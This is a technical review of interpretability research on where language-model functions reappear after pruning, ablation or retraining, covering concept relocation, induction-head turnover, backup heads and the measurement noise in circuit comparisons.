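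Saliency is therefore a relative rank. About half of the ranked neurons are salient in any model, however well that model recognizes places. If every neuron's response to place names shrank by 90%, no saliency value would change. A neuron can also be salient even if its layer computed nothing about places, because the residual stream carries forward the output of earlier layers.

### How far performance recovered

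The table gives the average F1 score over three runs. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of names it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| | DistilBERT, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
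| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of its ability to recognize names and regained most of it within two epochs. But these scores cover all four kinds of name, so the pruning removed much more than the concept of a place. The retraining data also contained labelled place names, so the models relearned the concept directly, which is easier than recovering it by training on unrelated text.

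In DistilGPT2, pruning random neurons lowered the score more than four times as much as pruning the place-name neurons. Lo and colleagues argue that random pruning causes slower, less directed recovery because it does not target a coherent concept. A simpler explanation is that they selected neurons DistilGPT2 could mostly do without. They ran the random comparison only on DistilGPT2, so it is unclear how much of DistilBERT's collapse came from losing those particular neurons rather than from losing half the network.

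DistilGPT2 also finished with a higher score than it had before pruning. The original training lasted three epochs and the retraining added eight, so the extra training alone may explain the gain. The researchers would have had to train an unpruned copy for the same eight extra epochs to separate recovery from ordinary learning.

### Whether the concept moved to earlier layers

Lo and colleagues conclude that concepts from later layers return in earlier ones. Their evidence is the share of all salient neurons that each layer contains:

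| Model and layer | Before pruning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, layer 4 | 14% | 20% |
| DistilBERT, layer 6 (last) | 22% | 9% |
| DistilGPT2, layer 5 | 15% | 21% |
| DistilGPT2, layer 6 (last) | 26% | 8% |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 11% | 8% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 (last) | 1% | 11% |

GPT-2 does not fit the claim. After retraining, its salient neurons were spread almost evenly over layers 1 to 12, and the last layer had gained the most. Their average position was layer 6.6 both before pruning and after retraining.

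DistilBERT's shift may reflect which neurons the pruning left in place. Pruning the most salient half of the model removed the most neurons from the late layers, including roughly 590 of the 768 in layer 6, compared with 360 in layer 4. Layer 6 was left with 6.5% of the surviving neurons and had 9% of the salient ones after retraining, compared with 15% and 20% for layer 4. A surviving neuron was therefore about equally likely to be salient in either layer.

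This calculation treats the percentages as plain shares. The paper describes them as adjusted for the number of unpruned neurons in each layer, which would make DistilBERT's shift real, but the DistilGPT2 percentages fit plain counts exactly. Other results for DistilBERT also suggest that the last layer remained important. After retraining, the paper lists a saliency of 0.83 for layer 6 and 0.75 for layer 4. Judging by the neurons' numbers, four of the five most salient after two epochs were in layer 6. When Lo and colleagues repeated the experiment with names of people, layer 6 again had the highest average saliency after retraining.

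The paper's "before" and "after" columns for DistilGPT2 appear to be swapped. In the random-pruning experiment, the same kind of model had 21% of its salient neurons in layer 5 and 7% in layer 6 before pruning, which matches the "after" column above. The decimals in the paper also suggest a swap, because they fit a total of 1,300 salient neurons before pruning and 2,700 afterwards. Pruning half of the neurons should have reduced the total.

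With the columns exchanged, the last layer's share rises from 8% to 26%. It rose by a similar amount after random pruning, from 7% to 28%, so the apparent contrast between the two kinds of pruning largely disappears. The corrected figures also show what fraction of each layer's available neurons were salient:

| DistilGPT2 layer | Salient before pruning, out of all neurons | Salient after retraining, out of surviving neurons |
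|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2% |
| 1 | 53% | 57% |
| 2 | 62% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 70% |
| 4 | 69% | 78% |
| 5 | 73% | 90% |
| 6 | 27% | 60% |

On this reading, the concept returned to roughly the same layers as before, with the largest increase in the last layer. The results from the three models give little support for a general move toward earlier layers. The concept seems to have returned wherever neurons remained to represent it.

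### Whether similar neurons took over

Lo and colleagues also asked which neurons relearn a concept. They suspected that some are "primed" because they already respond to something similar. To test this, they found the five tokens that activated a neuron most strongly before pruning and the five that did so after retraining. They converted the tokens to word vectors, averaged each set, and measured the cosine similarity between the two averages.

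Before pruning, one neuron in DistilBERT's last layer responded to surnames such as "Wilcox" and "Navarro". After two epochs of retraining, it responded to the place names "Congo", "Delhi" and "Hague". Another neuron, in layer 5, initially responded to a mix of words that included "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs the mix included "Damascus" and "Venezuelan", and after eight it included both "Malaysian" and "Bronze". Lo and colleagues take this as a sign that a neuron can hold an old concept and a relearned one together. They wrote in an earlier version that their results demonstrate this, but changed the claim to "suggest" in the published abstract.

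Other neurons seem to have taken on a concept without having responded to anything related before retraining. One of the most salient neurons after retraining responded to parts of place names, such as "Aires" and "Lumpur", but had previously responded to "106", "39", "57", "Homer" and "Says".

The wider evidence for priming is weak. In DistilGPT2, most neurons had a similarity above 0.5 whether or not they had relearned the concept, so high similarity did not distinguish the neurons that took over. In DistilBERT, the more salient neurons tended to have higher similarity, but comparing whole layers gives the opposite result. These are the averages for names of people after eight epochs:

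| DistilBERT layer | Saliency | Similarity to earlier concept |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0.04 |

The layer that represented the concept most strongly had changed the most. Lo and colleagues caution that the relationship is unclear. Five tokens also give only a limited description of a neuron, especially one that responds to several unrelated things.

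### Whether the pruned neurons could learn again

A concept has relocated only if it returns somewhere new. If retraining could change the weights that pruning had set to zero, some of the pruned neurons may have relearned their old function.

Lo and colleagues never state that they held those weights at zero, and the evidence in their paper is mixed. A caption describes the pruned neurons as inactive after retraining. But the abstract refers to tracking the concept "in pruned neurons during retraining", and the pseudocode allows for pruned neurons to be among those that relearn.

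GPT-2's percentages suggest that some pruned neurons learned again. They are consistent with a total of 4,600 salient neurons both before pruning and after retraining, including 524 in layer 11 before and 354 after. Those add up to 878, but the layer has only 768 neurons, so at least 110 must have been salient both times. Pruning should have removed every neuron that was salient at the start. DistilGPT2's figures, once the columns are exchanged, are consistent with ranking only the surviving neurons, so the procedure may have differed between models.

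### Heads disabled throughout training

Keeping a component disabled during training removes this ambiguity, because the component cannot regain its function. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) did this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, using a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Each sequence contained two images, each followed by a label, and then a third image from one of the same two classes. The model had to output the matching label. The labels were random in every sequence, so the model could succeed only by finding the earlier image from the same class and copying the label after it, which is what induction heads do.

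In ordinary training, several second-layer heads learned to do this. Head 3 emerged first and became the strongest. Removing head 3 from the finished model left accuracy at about 98%, and so did removing all the other second-layer heads instead. The weaker heads together therefore performed about as well as head 3 alone.

Singh and colleagues then retrained the model from the same starting weights with only one second-layer head active, and repeated this for each of the eight. Every head learned the task almost perfectly by itself, though more slowly than the full set. So if head 3 had been unavailable from the start, training would have built the function elsewhere.

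Which head would take over is harder to predict. Head 3 learned fastest when trained alone, which may explain why it emerges first in the full model. But head 1, the second to emerge in the full model, was the third slowest when trained alone. Singh and colleagues also trained head 3 with one other head at a time, and the order still did not match that of the full model. They suggest that interactions among three or more heads may determine the order.

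The researchers tested one explanation, that later heads learn to correct the mistakes head 3 still makes, and found mixed evidence. The other heads did no better on the sequences head 3 got wrong, so those sequences may simply have been harder. But when the researchers gave every head perfect attention, heads 1 and 5 almost never miscopied two of the labels head 3 copied least reliably.

These experiments show where a function can form in an untrained model. The surviving heads of a pretrained model already have other functions, which may make them slower to take over a removed function or less suited to it.

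### Controlling part of a computation

Singh and colleagues also held parts of the computation at chosen values while the rest of the model learned, a method they call clamping. The task has three main parts: a first-layer head passes on information about the previous token, a second-layer head finds the match, and that second head then copies the label. Normally the model's error stays flat for a long time and then falls suddenly. When they supplied the first two parts, so that the model had to learn only the copying, the error fell smoothly from the start.

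Singh and colleagues' explanation is that each part of the circuit is of little use until the others work, so improving one part does little to reduce the loss at first. The same reasoning might explain why a pruned model can recover much faster than it first learned. If pruning removes one part of a circuit and leaves the others working, retraining only has to rebuild the missing part. Singh and colleagues did not test this, because they trained every model from scratch.

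Clamping also led the model to learn a different method. The researchers forced one second-layer head to attend only to the wrong label and left the other heads free. The model learned to copy both labels and then use the clamped head to subtract the wrong one. When they clamped the head to attend equally to both labels, the model learned the task with other heads and did not use the clamped one. Clamping a component can therefore lead the model to learn a new method that uses it, which a search for the original method elsewhere would miss.

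A working component may still not suit the rest of a model. Singh and colleagues froze the first layers of trained models and trained a new second layer on top of each. The second layer learned much faster if both layers came from the same starting weights. All of the frozen layers did their part of the task, but they wrote the information into different directions of the residual stream, so the new second layer had to learn where to read it.

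### Resetting experts and heads in pretrained models

In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) imitated language loss after a brain injury by disabling parts of OLMoE, a pretrained mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 16 layers has 64 small networks called experts in place of a single MLP, and a router sends each token to eight of them. The researchers replaced the weights of selected experts with random values, froze those experts so they stayed disabled, and retrained only the intact ones.

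Damaging the top tenth of the experts linked to grammar lowered the model's accuracy at identifying which sentence in a pair was grammatical from 75.4% to 57.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Retraining on everyday dialogue raised accuracy to 65.4%, recovering 44% of the lost accuracy. Retraining on grammatical pairs raised it to 98.9%. Because this is well above the intact model's accuracy, much of the gain must be new learning.

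Because the damaged experts stayed frozen, the improvement had to come from changes to the intact ones. But the researchers measured only performance, so they cannot say which experts improved or whether a few took over. Some of the gain may have come from the intact experts learning to counteract the random output that the damaged experts were still adding to the residual stream, rather than from relearning grammar.

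Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, took the reverse approach and retrained only the damaged part. In the BLOOM family of language models, between 31% and 44% of attention heads are what Schallon calls collapsed, meaning they direct most of their attention to the first token whatever the text contains. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, Schallon randomly reset the weights that determine where 108 of these heads attend and what they read, set the heads' output weights to zero so that they would not disrupt the model at first, and froze everything else.

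All 108 reset heads stopped concentrating their attention on the first token within three epochs. This first round raised the number of heads that Schallon classed as healthy from 242 of 384 to 341, and a second round on 39 other heads raised it to 379. The reset was necessary, since 15 epochs of training without it recovered none of the heads. A component that is free to change may therefore still fail to take on a function if training cannot move it out of its current state.

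The frozen heads also behaved differently, although their weights had not changed. Of the roughly 200 heads frozen in the first round, 76 changed the share of attention they gave the first token by more than 0.05. In one head in layer 23, that share rose by 0.44. These changes must have come from different input from the retrained heads.

Schallon did not measure what any of the heads contribute, and a head that attends to more of the text may still do nothing useful with it. After both rounds, the model predicted its training text better, but its perplexity on 12 other prompts worsened from 21.5 to 28.8 (lower is better). A version retrained on general web text improved on new web text, from 32.4 to 29.3, but also got worse on the 12 prompts. Schallon attributes this to specialization in the training text. The experiment shows that retraining can revive selected heads, but Schallon did not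 trace a lost function to them.

### What studies of pruning and recovery measure

Developers often prune language models to make them cheaper to run, then retrain them to recover the lost performance. This should provide good evidence about where functions move, but most of the measurements are of how well the model performs.

Pruning many heads leaves less of the model to compensate before retraining begins. Gupta and colleagues removed half of the eligible heads in models of several sizes. When the removed heads included many of those that retrieve the right name, the remaining components still compensated for some of the loss, but less in larger models. When they removed heads at random, the average compensation was close to zero at every size. The pruning could also have removed heads that would have helped compensate.

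Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, come closer to measuring location. They pruned attention heads and MLP neurons from Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, then estimated how important each surviving part was before and after. The rank correlation between the two estimates was 0.95 to 0.98 with 10% of the parts removed, and 0.69 to 0.77 with half removed. The most and least important parts mostly kept their ranks, while those in the middle changed rank.

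These changes happened before any retraining, so they show how important each remaining part is depending on which parts were removed, as in the studies of self-repair. Salim and colleagues did not repeat the ranking after the recovery stage. They also compared parts only within the same layer, so their method could not have detected a function moving from one layer to another.

Their other results show why performance is a poor guide to where a function is located. The ability to follow instructions failed first. With 30% of the parts removed, the 8-billion-parameter model's instruction-following score fell from 0.74 to 0.41, while its knowledge and reasoning declined more slowly. In a separate analysis, models with half of their parts removed produced repetitive or incoherent text on 27% of school mathematics problems. Retraining on general instructions helped more than retraining on mathematics,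 even for mathematics scores. A rising score may therefore mean that the model can give a coherent answer again, not that it has rebuilt a lost skill in new components.

Other methods choose in advance where to restore what was removed. *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation* (2025) estimates what pruning has removed from the outputs of attention heads and adds it back at those heads. An improvement in performance would show that the heads are a useful place to intervene, but not that the same information would return there during ordinary retraining.

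Few studies appear to measure both how much performance recovers and where the removed function moves. In the studies described here, only Lo and colleagues mapped a removed concept before and after retraining, and their maps are unreliable. A stronger test would retrain the model with the removed components held at zero, then ablate the remaining components to find which ones the recovered behaviour depends on. It would also need an unpruned model with the same extra training as a control, because circuits can change during training even when nothing has been removed.

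A function may also return to its old place if the original components are still there. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) disrupted the name-completion circuit by fine-tuning a model on corrupted data, without removing any components. When they retrained the model on the original data, it relearned its original mechanisms.

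## How circuits move during training when nothing is removed

The components behind a behaviour can change during ordinary training. If a researcher ablates a head, retrains the model and finds that a head in another layer now performs the ablated head's function, that head might have taken over anyway. To claim that an ablation moved a function, researchers therefore need to estimate how much would have moved without it.

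### Turnover during pretraining

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed induction heads through the pretraining of three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers, and OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model.

The test used 2,000 sequences of random tokens. In each one, a token A is followed by a token B, and A appears again at the end. An induction head should attend from the second A to the B that followed the first. Xu scored every head at up to ten saved checkpoints per model:

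selectivity = attention to that B / average attention to other positions

A head with a selectivity of at least 50 counted as an induction head. Scoring every head at each checkpoint matters because tracing only the final model's induction heads backwards would miss heads that met this threshold earlier in training but no longer did by the end.

Induction heads appeared early. Pythia had them after about 6 billion tokens (2% of its training), OLMo after about 10 billion (0.3%), and OLMoE by its first published checkpoint, at 20 billion (0.4%). After that, the heads changed. Xu measured the overlap between the first and final sets as the number of heads in both, divided by the number in either. Together with the sizes of the final sets, the overlaps imply these counts:

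| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persisted | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Joined later | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Dropped out | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Overlap | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

The overlaps stay between 0.2 and 0.5 for any threshold from 30 to 100. Some of the changes are large. In OLMoE, the two heads that were most selective at the start fell from 165 to 3 (head 7.15) and from 156 to 1 (head 6.1), while head 9.8 rose from 25 to 165. Others are marginal, such as a head in OLMo that passed the threshold late and finished at 56. OLMo's overlap is the least certain, because Xu reports elsewhere in the paper that two of its three final heads had already passed the threshold at 10 billion tokens.

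The number of attention sinks, which are heads that attend mostly to the first token, grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, 11 to 202 in OLMo and 4 to 176 in OLMoE, and no head stopped being a sink once it had become one. In OLMoE, the number of heads that attend to their own position rose only from 37 to 44, but this small net change came from 22 heads leaving the group and 29 joining it.

A head can lose the induction pattern and still contribute to induction. Xu tested this by zeroing the heads that had lost the pattern. All three of these heads in Pythia had become attention sinks. Zeroing them lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed, but had no clear effect at the end of training. In OLMoE, accuracy fell by 10.3 points when the circuit first formed and by 4.0 points at the end of training. Most of OLMoE's remaining effect seems to come from heads like 6.1, which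 had begun attending from a token to its previous occurrence. Finding that occurrence is a step in induction, so head 6.1 probably changed roles within the circuit. The selectivity threshold detects only one of those roles and therefore overstates how many heads left the circuit.

By the end of training, the models predicted B correctly only about 4–5% of the time, yet the early ablations had lowered accuracy by more than 10 points. Accuracy on this test must therefore have at least halved, so the models' ability did not stay constant while the heads changed. Xu also had only one training run of each model.

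*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies a cleaner case, subject–verb agreement. It uses phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is". Pythia-1B chose correctly on 99.0% of sentence pairs at step 2,000 of 143,000, and on 94.8% at the end. To find the heads that carry the subject's number to the verb, the researchers mean-ablated each head and also swapped in its output from the matching sentence with a singular or plural subject. Heads 15.7 and 15.2 were the most important early on, but by step 18,000 head 13.7 had become the most important, so the main route had moved two layers earlier without any ablation during training.

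None of the models, including ten training runs of Pythia-410M, had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training. The neurons were more stable. In Pythia-1B, 18 of the 21 neurons in the circuit at step 18,000 were still in it at the end, though many had switched to working through a different head. When training error spiked in two of the smaller models, the number of neurons in the circuit rose sharply again.

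Other studies of pretraining also found that heads change roles. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that heads in Pythia-160M often lose their function and others replace them. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) counted 113 active heads early in training and 423 at the end, and found that specialized heads often became inactive again. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) found that three heads in layer 7 supported the same task at different times, and that by step 32,000 removing either of the earlier two improved the result.

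### Circuits before and after fine-tuning

Most retraining after an ablation resembles fine-tuning more than pretraining. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits while fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B without freezing anything. They usually trained the models on a target task together with a set of science questions, to preserve existing abilities. They treated each weight matrix as a separate component, so an attention head counts as four components and an MLP layer as two.

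To extract a circuit, they learn a mask that keeps a limited set of connections while reproducing the model's output. They learn one mask with the removal test and another with the restoration test from the earlier work on logic gates, which has the same first author, and then average the two. Each connection e also has a measured effect, I(e), which is how much the logits change under resample ablation from a paired prompt. They define movement as

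circuit distance = Σ |I(e) after − I(e) before|

summed over all connections and scaled by the largest range of effects. A separate measure, circuit stability, shows how reliable the extraction is. It is the rank correlation between the effects measured on two random samples, each containing a fifth of the task's data.

The table gives results for Mistral-7B, with distances in units of 10⁻⁵.

| Task | Attention distance | MLP distance | Attention stability | MLP stability |
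|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Facts (FEVER) | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Facts (zsRE) | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that skills move more than knowledge. They say that skills such as continuing a sequence depend on attention, while MLPs store facts. They think the stored knowledge is harder to move because MLPs have many more parameters than attention layers.

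The figures partly support this, since the two skills moved more than the two sets of facts. But attention moved more than MLPs even on the factual tasks, and MLPs moved almost twice as much on the skills as on the facts. Comparing attention with MLPs is also risky, because the model has thousands of attention matrices and only 64 MLP matrices, and the paper describes no correction for the number of connections. On a task of choosing gendered pronouns, the MLP distance was slightly higher than the attention distance (0.95 against 0.89).

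Attention distance was much larger on tasks the model initially did poorly. It averaged 1.64 over three tasks on which the model started below 40% accuracy, and 0.98 over three on which it started above 70%. When the researchers restricted the three high-accuracy tasks to examples the model already answered correctly, the average was still 0.97, so a behaviour can move even when the model has nothing left to learn about it.

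Training on other tasks at the same time also increased movement. For the task of continuing a repeated sequence, attention distance was 1.43 when the researchers trained on that task alone and 1.85 when they added ten others, so most of the movement occurred without competition from other tasks.

The evidence on conflict between tasks is weaker. Components are in conflict when two tasks need them in incompatible ways. As the share of such components rose from 5.9% to 15.6%, attention distance for the pronoun task rose from 1.44 to 1.67, but the number of other tasks also rose from two to five. The fairest comparison is between the two mixtures with five other tasks, where conflict rose from 12.5% to 15.6% and attention distance from 1.56 to 1.67, while MLP distance fell slightly.

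### How measurement noise can look like movement

Circuit distance adds up absolute differences, so random errors cannot cancel out. Suppose every measured effect contains independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Two measurements of the same unchanged model will then differ by an average of 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ, per connection, so the circuit will seem to have moved.

Sampling noise could account for some of the results from Mistral-7B, where stability is lower for the skills that appear to move most. Before any fine-tuning, two samples of the sequence-continuation data gave rankings with a correlation of only 0.63. But noise probably doesn't explain all of the apparent movement. After ten epochs of training on that task alone, stability had reached 0.89, but the distance from the original circuit was still 1.35. In the name-completion task, increasing the dataset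 from 500 to 100,000 examples raised attention stability from 0.55 to 0.70 but reduced attention distance by only 5%. If sampling noise were the main cause, the distance should have fallen much further. Measuring the distance between two extractions from the same unchanged model would show how much of the total is noise.

Extraction noise can be large. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that a popular gradient method finds significantly different circuits when researchers draw a new sample from the same data. The settings also affect the result. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) tested a Llama model on completing a range of years with a later year. Changing how the method combined scores and replaced values, with the model unchanged, reduced the overlap with a typical circuit to 0.086.

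Thresholds cause a related problem, because a circuit usually consists of the connections that score above one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, moving to a neighbouring threshold changed a circuit's size by a factor of two or three. If the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one, their overlap is only 0.33 to 0.5. Yet the move changed how well circuits transferred between types of input by at most 5.5 percentage points, so a circuit's membership can change a lot without much change in its function.

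*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) kept the top 5% of connections before and after fine-tuning, and found that most additions and deletions were in the middle layers. Keeping a fixed share holds the circuit's size constant, but the method still records a deletion and an addition when one connection falls just below the cut-off and another rises just above it, even if neither connection's effect changed much. The middle layers may simply have more connections near the cut-off.

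*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studied anchoring, in which a number in the prompt pulls the model's estimate toward it. Base models and their instruction-tuned versions shared 64–66% of their top connections, while the circuits for low and high anchors within a single model shared 66–71%. Instruction tuning therefore changed the circuit only slightly more than switching between low and high anchors did.

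*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) found much less overlap between individual neurons. Across three tasks and two pairs of models, only 8.5–29% of the 200 neurons in each circuit were the same before and after instruction tuning. This indicates near-total replacement only if two extractions from the same model would share many more neurons. Most circuit neurons were in the last few layers both before and after tuning. That is weak evidence that each function kept its place, because the neurons for all three tasks had nearly the same distribution over layers.

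One remedy is to extract the circuit many times with different settings. *CIRCUS* (2026) does this and records how often each connection appears, which separates a stable core from connections that depend on the analyst's choices. A change in the core would be better evidence of movement than a change in the other connections. As a different precaution, Xu measured selectivity toward random positions. At each of five Pythia checkpoints, 99% of these scores fell below a value between 1.45 and 2.08. The threshold of 50 is far higher, so chance is unlikely to explain the large changes in Pythia's induction heads.

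### Retraining an intact copy

To separate relocation from ordinary movement, a researcher can train two copies of the same model. One has the chosen components ablated and held at zero, and the other is intact. Both receive the same data in the same order, for the same number of steps. For each surviving component,

movement due to ablation = (change in the ablated copy) − (change in the intact copy)

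The starting measurement for the ablated copy should come after the ablation but before retraining. Otherwise, the result will include self-repair. Suppose a later head contributes 0.2 to a logit in the original model, 0.5 immediately after the ablation and 0.9 after retraining. In the intact copy, its contribution rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Retraining adds 0.4 in the ablated copy and 0.2 in the intact one, which leaves a difference of 0.2 to attribute to the ablation. Comparing only the original and final models would give 0.7.

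The subtraction has to be done component by component, because a difference in totals can understate the effect of the ablation. The total circuit distance could be 1.5 in the ablated copy and 1.4 in the intact one, a difference of only 0.1, even if the two copies had changed in entirely different places.

An intact copy is an imperfect control because it usually starts with higher accuracy and has less to learn. In the fine-tuning results, attention moved about 40% less on tasks the model already did well. Any damage that lowers performance might therefore increase movement, whatever the researcher removed. Researchers could test for this by adding a third copy and ablating unrelated components to cause the same loss of accuracy. Repeating the experiment with different data orders would show how much two intact copies diverge by chance.

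The closest published example is a control in *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026). The paper's main method alternates between pruning a model's least important connections and training a small set of added weights so that the remaining connections reproduce the original output. The control skips the pruning. Over 96 runs, the effective number of connections carrying a behaviour ended at a median of 0.99 times its starting value, and it stayed within 15% of that value in 92 runs.

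This is weak evidence that circuits stay still. The measure captures how widely a behaviour is spread, so it would not change if the behaviour moved to an equal number of different connections. The models were also trained to reproduce the original model's output, which an unpruned copy already does. When Senthil Kumar fine-tuned models on the tasks themselves, the same measure fell in 23 of 32 combinations of task and model, to 0.76 of its starting value.

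Two other studies include related controls. Singh and colleagues compared models that had disabled heads with an ordinary run from the same starting weights, but they trained the models from scratch. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the same fine-tuning with and without frozen layers, and with an equal number frozen elsewhere. Lo and colleagues had no unpruned control, so even if they had accurately mapped where place names returned, they could not have shown that the pruning moved them.

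## What predicts where a function goes

Comparing an ablated model with an intact copy can show that a function moved, but only after the ablation. Anyone trying to protect or remove a function would want to predict where it might go. Several measurements correlate with the destination. Some point to a particular component, while others indicate only a layer or how strongly a component will respond. In most cases, researchers tested these measurements when they already knew where the function had gone.

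### Heads that already resemble the lost one

The simplest guess is that when a head is ablated, a head that already behaves like it takes over. The name movers attend from the last position to the correct name, so Gong and colleagues ranked the other heads of GPT-2 Small by how strongly they attend this way in the intact model. Head 10.6, for example, gives that name 0.29 of its attention. This ranking uses no ablation, yet it identifies the eight documented backup heads with a ROC-AUC of 0.96, slightly above the 0.941 of conditional co-ablation.

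Much of that score comes from depth. All eight documented backups are in the last three layers, which hold only 33 of the 141 candidate heads. A rule that placed those 33 heads above all the others, in no particular order, would already score

(108 + 25/2) / 133 ≈ 0.91

because each backup would outrank the 108 earlier heads and tie with the 25 other late ones. When Gong and colleagues compared only the heads in the last three layers, the score for attention fell to 0.79, while conditional co-ablation still scored 0.91. Co-activation, the other successful measure from the intact model, fell from 0.93 to 0.78.

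Attention also shows only where a head reads from. The negative heads also attend to the right name but lower its logit, so attention alone cannot separate them from backups. Across all the candidates, a head's attention to the right name barely correlates (0.09) with how much its importance grows after the name movers are removed. A researcher would also think to check this attention pattern only after learning how the circuit works. Gong and colleagues treat the result as after-the-fact support, not as a general way to find backups.

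A second experiment in their appendix comes closer to a forecast because it picked out candidate backup heads without using ablation data. They first selected heads that attend to the right name and also copy whatever name they attend to. They presumed that the three with the largest direct effects were the name movers. They then set aside any other head whose direct effect was close to that of the weakest of those three, and treated the five weak contributors that remained as dormant backups.

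The procedure picked out exactly the three documented name movers. Three of the five predicted backups are on the documented list, which is a modest success, since five heads drawn at random from the last three layers would match at least three about 8% of the time. The ablation that followed is better evidence. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and compared the five heads with controls from the same layers that had similar effects when ablated alone:

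| After removing the name movers | Five predicted backups | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in direct contribution | 0.187 | 0.047 |
| Further margin lost when also ablated | 0.197 | −0.062 |
| Further margin lost when frozen at intact outputs | 0.514 | 0.134 |

The predicted heads responded more than the controls on every measure, and the result held in all 20 tested versions of the selection rule. The two predicted heads missing from the documented list, 11.1 and 11.6, may well belong on it. Ahmad and colleagues classed 11.6 as a backup and measured a reliable slope of −0.06 for it.

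However, the rule missed five of the eight documented backups. Its criteria also came from a circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had already mapped using ablations, so Gong and colleagues knew roughly what a backup in this circuit looks like. Nobody has shown that the same method works for a function whose backups are still unknown.

### Alignment between weights

A component can respond to a lost signal only if it reads that signal, and the weights partly determine what it reads. Suppose an upstream neuron adds a multiple of the vector w to the residual stream. A later neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its own read vector r, so the upstream neuron's influence on that input is proportional to r·w. Ahmad and colleagues therefore measured

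alignment = |r·w| / (‖r‖ ‖w‖)

for each later unit in their true-or-false experiment, taking the largest value if the unit had several read vectors or the model had two core neurons. They then expressed the result in standard deviations above the average for 2,000 random readers in the same layer. The calculation needs only the model's weights, without running a single prompt.

Alignment predicted how strongly a unit responds to the core. Over the 81 later units, its rank correlation with the size of the slope was 0.73, and it was positive in every model:

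| Model | Units | Rank correlation with size of slope |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 20 | 0.56 |
| Gemma | 22 | 0.82 |
| Qwen | 16 | 0.82 |
| Mistral | 23 | 0.73 |

The score doesn't give the direction of the response. A strongly aligned unit could be a counterweight or a relay, and only an intervention can show which.

It is also unclear whether alignment predicts compensation specifically. It correlates about as well with the effect each unit has in the intact model (0.68 to 0.86 in the four models). Under the linear law, a unit's intact effect is its own term plus its slope, so anything that correlates with the slope will tend to correlate with the intact effect, and vice versa. Ahmad and colleagues recalculated the slopes without the intact measurements, and the correlations remained between 0.43 and 0.83. But they accept that this doesn't fully separate the slope from the intact effect, and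 claim only that the weights can be used to predict how strongly a unit is coupled to the core.

Alignment matters only if the unit comes after the core. One neuron in Qwen has an alignment score 14 standard deviations above random readers, among the highest in the study, but it is in the same layer as the first core neuron, so it cannot receive either core neuron's output. Its slope is 68 times smaller than its alignment would suggest. Of 16 such unreachable units, 13 had smaller slopes than expected. This suggests that the correlation reflects a real connection and not just a shared vocabulary of truth and falsity.

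For attention heads, the prediction also depends on which weights are compared. A head's query and key weights determine where it attends, and its value weights determine what it copies. In the name-completion circuit, Ahmad and colleagues measured how strongly the name movers' output weights feed into each of these in the ten later heads. The query score had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the size of the slope, while the key and value scores had weak negative correlations (−0.25 and −0.26). This fits the earlier finding that name movers change where later heads attend. The score used for neurons does not measure this route, so it would have missed the main connection in this circuit. Because there were only ten heads, Ahmad and colleagues describe the result as a correspondence and not a predictor.

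Weight alignment and attention patterns also point to different heads. Head 10.6 attends like a backup head but has no reliable slope, while head 10.7, which suppresses names, has the largest slope. Weight alignment may therefore be better for finding heads that stop suppressing an answer than heads that take over producing it.

### The next component that can do the job

Under the iterative inference hypothesis, depth predicts where a function goes. On this view, many layers do similar work, each updating the residual stream to reduce the remaining error in the final prediction, rather than preparing something specific that a later layer needs. Rushing and Nanda point out that models build up the correct token's logit gradually, through several components, and can still be fairly accurate without their last layer.

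As described for the name movers, the first head able to act on a cue does so and signals that the job is done. Ablating that head removes the signal but leaves the cue, so the next capable head downstream should take over.

The best evidence for a "done" signal is the self-repressing head described earlier, which did less when it received its own output. But Rushing and Nanda also found self-reinforcing heads, which did more, and heads that showed a mixture of the two. Their test also measured how a head responds to its own output, whereas the hypothesis is that one head's output reduces what a different head does. The name movers' effect on the backup heads fits the hypothesis more closely, but that evidence comes from a single circuit.

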